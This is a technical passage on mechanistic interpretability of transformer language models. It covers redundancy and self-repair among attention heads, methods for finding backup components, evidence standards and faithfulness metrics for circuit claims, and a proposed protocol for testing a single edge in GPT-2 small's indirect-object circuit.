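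Two large weights can also cancel. One feature in the model is active on line breaks in code, and its largest positive weights come from position in the text. Position affects the feature both directly and through attention, but these two effects offset each other almost exactly, leaving a roughly constant input. The large weights are therefore not evidence that the feature tracks position. The weights that matter most are negative and stop the feature from responding to other whitespace.

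When Turner and colleagues removed the least effective 70% of the virtual weights, the prediction error on new text rose by only about 0.01 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), compared with a total of 3.38. Removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. Removing the smallest weights instead raised the error much more at every level of pruning. The most effective weights were consistently helpful, but the moderately effective ones included both helpful and harmful weights.

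Most virtual weights in this model are therefore dispensable, but too many remain to read individually. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average. Some of those averages are too close to zero to distinguish from noise, but Turner and colleagues estimate that the model contains tens of millions of helpful weights.

The evidence for the same phenomenon in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model, is weaker. Anthropic researchers had earlier found that many of its virtual weights went unused across millions of tokens, because the two features each one connects were never active together. They suspected interference but had no further evidence for it. Negative weights could have another explanation, because one feature may suppress the other so strongly that the two never occur together.

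All these weights link tokens, positions, features and outputs, not heads. A composition score between two heads combines thousands of pairs of directions, some of which may be useful and others interference. The one-layer model also has no later attention layer to receive its heads' outputs. These results make it likely that part of the overlap between heads in larger models is interference, but they don't show how much.

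### When removing a component changes little

A small causal effect can be as misleading as a high composition score, because it can make a useful head look unimportant. In Singh and colleagues' model, head 3 is the strongest induction head in the second layer. Removing it lowered accuracy by only about 1%, and removing any other second-layer head had almost no visible effect. But head 3 alone reached 98% accuracy with the other seven second-layer heads switched off, and those seven together reached about 98% without it.

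This redundancy also hid connections in the first layer. When Singh and colleagues removed one previous-token head at a time, only head 2 seemed to have a strong effect. When they tested each head with the others switched off, they found that heads 1 and 5 could also support the induction heads. A head that can support them alone may still contribute little in the intact model, so this test shows which paths are available but not how much the model relies on each.

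Accuracy makes the problem worse because it has a ceiling. Suppose three heads each add 4 to the logit of the correct label relative to the wrong one. Removing one head reduces the difference from 12 to 8, but the model still gives the correct answer every time, and its probability for that answer falls only from 99.9994% to 99.97%. This can happen without any change in the other heads. Measuring the logit difference would reveal the loss.

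Wang found redundancy on a larger scale in GPT-2 small. The test text was a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy, so a model that can copy from context should predict the second block much better than the first. When Wang fixed the outputs of the five induction heads at their averages, this advantage fell by 60.8%. Fixing a group of 30 heads that includes those five reduced it by 94.7%, while fixing random groups of the same size from the same layers reduced it by a median of 1.9%.

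Wang had found the group of 30 by looking for clusters of strong links in the weights. Its other 25 members have little effect individually, so someone testing heads one at a time would probably have dismissed them. The experiment doesn't show which of the 25 matter, or whether they copy tokens themselves or only support heads that do. But it is a good example of using weights to find components that ordinary ablation misses.

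### Self-repair

Removing a component can also cause other components to change their output and compensate. Researchers call this self-repair, and the best-known case is the backup name movers in the IOI circuit. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured it again in GPT-2 small in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing all three name movers changed the logit difference by only 0.28 from its original 2.57. Removing the name movers and the eight known backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of removing each group separately.

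Self-repair isn't specific to that circuit. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer was knocked out during factual recall, another increased its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measured what happened when individual heads were removed from Pythia-1B, across a million tokens of ordinary text. Self-repair occurred for many heads in the later layers, but it was usually incomplete and left a small, noticeable change in the logits. Tests that remove a single head will therefore often underestimate its effect without hiding it entirely.

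*Copy Suppression* (McDougall et al., 2023) separates two of the mechanisms by which other heads in the IOI circuit compensate when the name movers stop promoting a name such as "Mary". The negative name movers reduce the logit of a name that the model is already about to predict, so they suppress "Mary" less when the name movers no longer promote it. The backup heads normally attend less to the name because of what the name movers write. Without that signal, they attend to it more and copy it.

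Layer normalisation can also contribute, because removing a large output can make it scale up everything else. Rushing and Nanda attribute part of self-repair to this effect. But it can't be the main explanation for the IOI backups, because Gong and colleagues identified those heads even more clearly when they kept the normalisation fixed.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most of what looks like repair was already there before the ablation. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the difference between the two answers. The researchers varied the true/false signal in these neurons gradually and measured how much later components (mostly single neurons or single directions in a head's output) supported the correct answer.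 They model that support as

E(λ) = own + γλ

where λ is 1 in the unaltered model, 0 when the signal is halfway between true and false, and −1 when it has switched completely. The constant γ is the strength of the connection. If γ is negative, the component supports the correct answer more as the original signal weakens, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight.

For instance, if own is 1 and γ is −1, the component contributes 0 in the unaltered model, 1 at the halfway point and 2 after a complete switch. The same rule produces all three values, even though the component appears to become active only when the model is altered.

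Of the 81 later components Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the response at two intermediate ones, with a typical error of 9% of the component's range. This is good evidence against a sudden switch within the tested range. The share of counterweights is less informative, because they selected components that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. On the IOI task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

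These experiments also compare weights directly with causal effects. Components whose read weights aligned better with what the main neurons write tended to have a γ of larger magnitude, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. But alignment didn't show whether γ was positive or negative, so the weights alone are a reasonable guide to which components will respond most, but not to whether they will help restore the answer or make the damage worse. Alignment was about as closely related to a component's effect in the unaltered model, so it isn't specific to self-repair.

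The amount of repair also depends on the kind of ablation. Suppose a neuron has activity 6 on true statements and 2 on false ones. Setting it to zero puts every statement below the value for false ones, which gives later components a stronger "false" signal than any normal prompt would. Ahmad and colleagues point out that the same ablation therefore disturbs some prompts much more than others, and that measurements of self-repair from different ablations are hard to compare.

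### Finding a dormant backup

Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be impossible to distinguish from an irrelevant component in the unaltered model. Both can have the same activity, the same gradient and no effect when removed. The difference appears only when the main component is missing. Their method, conditional co-ablation, therefore tests each candidate twice:

1. Remove the candidate from the unaltered model and measure how much the output changes.
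2. Remove the main components, then remove the candidate as well, and measure the additional change.
3. Subtract the size of the first change from the size of the second. A backup should have a large positive result.

One test of conditional co-ablation is whether it ranks the eight known backup name movers in GPT-2 small above the other 133 heads. Its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, was 0.941, where guessing would score 0.5. The best method that used only the unaltered model, an improved form of attribution patching, scored 0.665.

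They also removed other sets of three heads, chosen to disturb the model about as much as removing the name movers. The AUC fell to about 0.40, so the method identifies backups for particular heads, not just heads that respond to any damage. They then removed the name movers while holding the selected heads at their original outputs. The logit difference dropped sharply, which confirms that the selected heads were carrying out the repair.

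Some circuits seem to have no compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a search for such a backup in four models. The researchers identified a circuit for the concept of animacy, removed its edges and ran the same discovery method on what was left. They found no other small circuit that reproduced the behaviour, but acknowledge that a backup could still be spread over many edges or appear only with different data.

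Discovery methods can also find several circuits for one behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes circuits that do the same job with different edges, and attributes the differences to the method choosing among equivalent options when the input varies. An edge missing from one published circuit may therefore work just as well as one that is included.

### Four combinations of weights and effects

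Whether a weight score and a causal effect agree or disagree, there is usually more than one possible explanation:

| Weights | Effect | Possible explanations | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Large | The aligned directions carry the signal, or the effect runs through an MLP and the alignment is a coincidence | Hold the MLPs fixed and patch only the part of the signal in the aligned directions |
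| Strong | Small | The task doesn't use the channel, the signal is the same on both prompts, the softmax or later layers ignore it, or another component replaces it | Follow the signal from sender to receiver to answer, and see where the change disappears |
| Weak | Large | A low-gain channel carries a strong signal, or the signal passes through an MLP | Multiply the recorded signal by the receiver's weights, then patch with the MLPs held fixed |
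| Weak | Small | The two heads have no useful connection, another task uses the channel, or the connection belongs to a dormant backup | Try other prompts, then repeat the patch after removing the components it might back up |

The combination of strong weights and a small causal effect has the most possible causes, so it helps to check them in order. The first check is to multiply what the sender writes on the original and counterfactual prompts by the receiver's read weights. If the result is close to zero on both prompts, the task doesn't use the channel. If it is large but the same on both, the patch didn't change anything, and a different counterfactual prompt might.

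If the signal does differ, the next step is to check the receiver's attention and output. When neither changes, the signal may be too weak to affect the softmax, or other heads may be supplying the same information. Patching those heads at the same time can separate the two explanations. When the receiver changes but the answer doesn't, patching the edge again with all the later heads held at their original outputs tests whether those heads were compensating. If the answer now changes, they were. If it still doesn't, the change in the receiver may not reach the answer, or the chosen metric may not detect it.

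Head 8.3 has a strong link to name mover 9.9, but the link had almost no effect on IOI prompts. Merullo and colleagues measured the attention of 9.9 itself, so compensation by later heads can't explain their result. An unused channel is the most likely explanation, but recording what 8.3 contributes to the attention scores of 9.9 would test this more directly.

A small effect on one task is not enough to classify a strong link as interference. The link could be useful on text that the task doesn't include, so Turner and colleagues measured helpfulness over very large amounts of ordinary text.

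Weak weights and a small effect are the usual sign that two heads don't interact, but no finite set of tests can prove that they don't. Conditional co-ablation can expose a dormant backup only if the researcher removes the components it backs up. Researchers already knew which three heads to remove in the IOI circuit, but they would have to guess in a less familiar one.

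## Which evidence supports which claim about a circuit

The sentence "head 8.10 connects to head 9.9" can be a claim about the weights or about how the model predicts "Mary" over "John", and the second claim needs much more evidence. The table lists six claims, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| The two heads could communicate | A weight score clearly above that of other pairs in the same layers |
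| Their activity is related | A correlation over many prompts that exceeds what unrelated heads reach by chance |
| This edge matters on this task | Path patching of the edge, with controls |
| The edge carries this particular information | Patches that change one variable at a time and shift the output in the predicted direction |
| These edges together explain the behaviour | Tests of the whole circuit for faithfulness, completeness and minimality |
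| The mechanism holds beyond the tested prompts | Correct predictions about new kinds of prompt |

A stronger claim doesn't always imply the weaker ones. An edge can matter even if the two heads' activity is uncorrelated, for example when the sender's output barely varies.

### Evidence for a single edge

*Implementational Mode*, a web page with no named author, date or sign of peer review, sets out criteria for "connectomic" claims (those about which components feed which). It requires path patching of the claimed edge, because replacing a head's whole output shows only that the head matters. Patching that edge must have a much larger effect than patching comparable edges, and the influence must run in one direction. Agreement between weight scores and patching is optional but strengthens the claim. The page does not count layer order, attention patterns or correlated activity as sufficient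 evidence.

Making the weights optional is reasonable, because a low-gain channel can carry a strong signal. The requirement about direction adds little, because a later head can't influence an earlier one while the model computes a token. The page's worked IOI example is also unreliable, since it lists 5.1 and 5.5 as duplicate-token heads, but Wang and colleagues classed 5.5 as an induction head and left 5.1 out of the circuit.

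Suppose that patching the edge from 8.10 to the queries of 9.9 lowers the logit difference by 0.2. Four comparisons help to interpret this number:

- Other edges from 8.10. If patching 8.10 into most heads in layer 9 has a similar effect, the result shows that 8.10 matters but not that this edge is special.
- Random edges between the same two layers, which show how large an effect an arbitrary edge has.
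- Prompts that played no part in finding the edge. The largest of thousands of noisy estimates is usually an overestimate, so the effect tends to shrink on new prompts.
- A second counterfactual in which the signal should also differ. An effect that appears with only one kind of replacement may depend on some detail of that replacement.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turn the comparison with random edges into a formal test. They add a random path from input to output to a published circuit, then remove one of the new edges and record how much the circuit's score changes. For the IOI circuit, they drew 10,000 of these random edges. Removing a necessary edge should change the score more than removing at least 90% of the random ones. Because they test many edges in each circuit, they also apply a correction that makes any one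 edge less likely to fail by chance.

The random edges must resemble the edge being tested. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, and 792 (8%) are in the same layer, where the effect is zero by construction. Including those pairs would make any real edge look stronger by comparison. *A Path Already Walked*, an anonymous draft of a workshop proposal still under review, therefore recommends a null model that preserves layer order, the density of edges between each pair of layers, and the family of prompts.

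Under the proposal, anyone who makes a graph claim should also declare the nodes, how measured effects become edges, the prompts, the null model and the behaviour the graph should predict. Each of these choices can change the answer, so a researcher who makes them only after seeing the results could find almost any structure. For a single edge, the researcher should also declare whether signals may pass through MLPs and whether positive and negative effects can cancel.

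### Evidence for what an edge carries

A large patching effect doesn't show what the patched signal means. To test that, researchers can change a single variable in the counterfactual prompt, keep the others fixed, and predict beforehand which way the output will move.

Wang and colleagues did this when they separated the S-inhibition heads' name signal from their position signal. A simple formula fits their results for all six combinations of the two signals, with an average error of 7% of the original logit difference:

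logit difference ≈ 2.31 · position + 0.99 · name

Position is coded as 1 for the original signal and −1 for the opposite one. The name is coded as 1 for the original, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. Position has more than twice as much effect on the logit difference as the name. Replacing the heads' outputs with ones from sentences with a longer opening left the logit difference almost unchanged (3.57 compared with 3.56), so the position signal probably encodes the distance between the two mentions rather than their absolute place in the text.

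These experiments replaced the output of all four heads together, so they can't show what 8.10 sends. In *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the heads by searching for those that best matched each variable. Heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 matched position best, and 8.10 matched the name best. The matches were rough, with mean squared errors of 2.45 for position and 2.82 for the name. These correspond to typical errors of about 1.6 logits, almost half the original logit difference. Using learned directions inside the heads instead of whole heads reduced the mean squared errors to 2.20 and 2.08.

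The same kind of test can also count against a plausible explanation. Mueller and colleagues hypothesised that a model adding two-digit numbers stores whether to carry the one. If so, inserting that signal from 30 + 47, which needs no carry, into 17 + 25 should change the answer from 42 to 32. In Gemma-2 the interventions worked no better than chance. In Llama-3.1 even the best location gave the predicted result only 65% of the time. The models may not use a carry variable, or they may store it in a form that the method can't isolate.

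### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Evidence for individual edges doesn't establish that the edges together explain the behaviour. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a whole circuit. Let F be the average logit difference, M the model and C the circuit, with every head outside C fixed at its average output. M∖K and C∖K are the model and the circuit with a set of components K also removed.

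- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small, so the circuit performs about as well as the model.
- Completeness: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every set K taken from the circuit, so the two stay similar under further damage.
- Minimality: for every component v in the circuit, there is a set K for which |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large, so v makes a difference under at least some conditions.

Suppose a model has two parallel routes to the answer, and either is enough. A circuit with only the first route is perfectly faithful but incomplete. Removing that route from both the circuit and the model reveals this, because the circuit then fails while the model still answers through the second route. This redundancy is also why the minimality test first removes a set K of other components. In a circuit with both routes, removing one component of the first has no effect unless the second is also removed.

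The IOI circuit seemed complete when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, the logit differences of the circuit and the model were up to 3.09 apart, which is 87% of the original logit difference. Every head met the minimality criterion, though some changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

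"Interpretability in the Wild" describes a simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers. It was about as faithful as the full circuit, but removing random sets of heads was enough to show that it was incomplete. A high faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence that a circuit includes everything the model uses.

### Formal tests of published circuits

Shi and colleagues tested six circuits, including two that researchers had hard-coded into small transformers. Besides the minimality test based on random edges, they used two other strict tests:

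- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the model should be about equally likely to score higher. A circuit fails if the data show that its chance of scoring higher is outside the range from 40% to 60%.
- Independence: after the circuit's removal, the remaining model's scores should have no statistical relationship with the full model's.

Both hard-coded circuits passed all three tests. The IOI circuit and a GPT-2 small circuit for completing a span of years failed all three. An induction circuit from a small model passed the independence and minimality tests, and a docstring circuit passed only minimality. Passing equivalence or independence means only that the test found no difference, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests miss a real difference.

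The IOI circuit did better in easier tests. It was more faithful than random circuits 90% the size of the whole model, and removing it did more damage than removing the same number of edges from outside it. However, about 20% of its edges could be removed without much loss of faithfulness. The circuit is therefore an important part of the model, but not a complete and minimal one.

Damage alone is a poor measure of a circuit. When Shi and colleagues patched in counterfactual activations, replacing only the IOI circuit did more damage than replacing the entire model. This did not happen when they set activations to zero instead.

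### How the ablation changes the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured the IOI circuit's faithfulness in several reasonable ways. Replacing edges outside the circuit instead of heads, which better matches a claim about edges, gave a median score well over 100%, compared with the original 87%. Scores were lower when they used activations from another prompt instead of averages, and when they ablated every token position instead of only the positions the circuit leaves out. The circuit was also more faithful on prompts that mention the repeated name first.

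The percentage of the model's logit difference that a circuit recovers also depends on whether we average over prompts before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Averaging first gives 2 out of 2.5, or 80%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. On real IOI prompts, a few of the per-prompt percentages were in the tens of thousands. The circuit often doesn't match the model on individual prompts, even though it does on average.

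Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Their clearest example is a small hard-coded transformer that calculates the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only token positions, which are the same in every prompt. Patching that edge from another prompt therefore has no effect, while setting it to zero destroys information the model needs, so the edge belongs to the circuit only under zero ablation. Earlier work had judged three search methods against the zero-ablation circuit and found that they failed to recover it fully, but all three were perfect when judged against the patching circuit. Reports of faithfulness scores therefore need to state which ablation was used.

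### Benchmark results

MIB gives researchers a common procedure. Methods rank a model's edges, and the benchmark builds circuits of increasing size from the ranking. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. A value of 1 is a perfect match. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under f across circuit sizes, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between f and 1, and 0 is best. A circuit that prefers the right answer twice as strongly as the model does improves CPR but worsens CMD, so CMD is the better guide to whether a circuit explains what the model does.

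The table shows results from Mueller and colleagues on the IOI task. The first column comes from a model they trained to contain a known circuit. It gives the probability that a method ranks an edge in that circuit above one outside it, so higher is better. The other columns show CMD.

| Method | Known circuit | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 | Gemma-2 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
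| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| The same, with gradients averaged along a path between the two inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes (no intervention) | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

Correct measurements of individual edges don't guarantee a good circuit. Exact patching had the lowest CMD on GPT-2 small, but it did worse than a random ranking on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples because it is slow, and that the effects of single edges may not predict the effect of removing many together.

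*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the newest official results, from a competition whose private test set contains names and objects absent from the public data. Several methods reached a CMD of 0.02 on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, which leaves little room for improvement. One of them resampled the training prompts and discarded edges whose scores changed sign. It also did well on most other tasks, but it scored 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, compared with 0.09 for plain edge attribution patching. Another of these methods scored 0.57 on IOI in Qwen-2.5.

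Later papers report further gains from their own evaluations. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that RelP had the best CMD on three of five Llama 3.1 tasks and the second best on the other two. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compares its own method, JuntaLearner, with another newer method, MAttr, on the public test set for twelve combinations of model and task. JuntaLearner had an average CMD of about 0.24, compared with 0.92 for MAttr. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits scored higher than the full model.

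These scores measure whether a method finds the right components. A circuit can have an excellent CMD even if nobody knows what any of its edges carries. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) proposes a separate benchmark for explaining components.

### Predictions beyond the tested prompts

Wang and colleagues used their account of the IOI circuit to predict a failure. If GPT-2 small picks the answer by avoiding the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause more errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause. The model then gave the wrong name the higher probability 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length didn't cause the errors.

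The prediction was correct, but the mechanism on these prompts differs from the one in the circuit. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which has no counterpart in the original sentences. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit. The result is better evidence that the model detects duplicates than that its heads are connected in the way the circuit describes.

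Automatically discovered circuits may transfer poorly even between versions of the IOI task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports tests of circuits that contain 5% of GPT-2's edges. A circuit found on ordinary two-person sentences had a faithfulness of only 0.07 on those sentences and −0.28 on passive ones. Because the circuit was unfaithful even on the sentences used to find it, this result is weak evidence about whether faithful circuits transfer.

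### Weights and interventions

The main argument for studying weights is that they don't depend on a choice of prompts. A connection that matters only on rare text is present in the weights even if nobody has tested the model on that text. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* adds that explanations based on activations make it hard to predict what a model will do on a different kind of input, or how to edit its weights precisely.

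A composition score doesn't distinguish useful connections from unused ones, such as interference weights. Patching does, but only for the prompts and replacements tested, and even then self-repair can hide a connection. Patching is stronger evidence that an edge matters on a given task. Weights are more useful for deciding which untested connections to examine.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* tries to combine structural and functional evidence using parameter decomposition, which splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces, each with one read direction and one write direction. A separate network estimates each piece's importance at each token, from 0 to 1. Training weakens the pieces estimated to be unimportant and penalises any change in the model's output. A piece with importance 0 may have any strength from zero to full, while a piece with importance 1 must stay intact.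 The method searches for the combination of allowed strengths that changes the output most.

Testing combinations matters because two pieces can cancel each other out. If one adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing only one changes it by 3. A test that removed all the supposedly unused pieces together would treat both as unused, although parameter decomposition counts them as important.

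The result describes the weights, but ablations determine which pieces it contains and when each one matters. This should help exclude connections that the model never uses. The result still depends partly on prompts, because the method learns the pieces and their importance from a particular body of text. So far the researchers have applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They used the pieces to manually edit how the model predicts emoticons, which suggests that the description was accurate enough for at least one planned change.

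### A protocol for the edge from 8.10 to 9.9

Wang and colleagues patched 8.10 into the queries of all three name movers at once, so their result is about the group. (Merullo and colleagues did measure 9.9 separately, but after editing weights.) A test of the single edge could go as follows:

1. Declare the choices. The nodes are heads, and the edge runs from 8.10's output at the last token to 9.9's query there. Layer 8's MLP, the only one between the two heads, stays at its original output. The measures are 9.9's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John", and the logit difference. Set aside some sentence templates and names for later.
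2. Compute the Q-composition score with layer normalisation's gains folded in. Layers 8 and 9 have 144 pairs of heads, and four of these join known S-inhibition heads to known name movers. Compare the score with those of the other 140.
3. Record 8.10's outputs and 9.9's queries on a mix of prompts with and without a repeated name. Compare their canonical correlation with those of the same 140 pairs.
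4. Patch the edge using sentences with three unrelated names. Do the same for 8.10's other edges into layer 9 and for the 140 comparison edges.
5. Repeat the patch on the prompts set aside, and with a second counterfactual, such as one with the names in the order John, Mary, Mary.
6. Test the content. The original order is John, Mary, John. The order Mary, John, Mary changes the repeated name but keeps its position, while Mary, John, John keeps the name and changes the position.

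If head 8.10 mainly carries the name, as the benchmark's results suggest, the order Mary, John, Mary should make head 9.9 attend less to "Mary", while Mary, John, John should change little. The shift will probably be small because this patch alters one edge from one of the four S-inhibition heads. When Wang and colleagues inverted the name signal in all four, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.77.

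| Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Only the weight score stands out | 8.10 could send a signal to 9.9's queries |
| The canonical correlation stands out | The heads' activity is related on these prompts, perhaps through a shared source |
| Patching changes 9.9's attention but not the logit difference | 8.10 influences 9.9, but this influence has no measurable effect on the answer |
| Patching changes both, but 8.10's other edges have similar effects | 8.10 matters on this task, with no special role for this edge |
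| Patching changes both by more than the comparison edges do, and the effect holds up in step 5 | This edge matters on the IOI task |
| In addition, 9.9 responds to a change of name but hardly to a change of position | The edge mainly carries which name is repeated |
| In addition, 9.9 responds to a change of position but hardly to a change of name | The edge mainly carries where the repeated name first occurred |
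| Patching changes neither measure | The edge has no detectable effect with these prompts and replacements |

The chance that an arbitrary edge's effect on the logit difference exceeds all 140 comparison effects is 1 in 141, or about 0.7%. Such a result is convincing for an edge chosen in advance, but not for the best of thousands in a search.

An ordinary weight score between two heads doesn't invalidate a convincing patching result, but it would be a reason to look for a low-gain channel between them.
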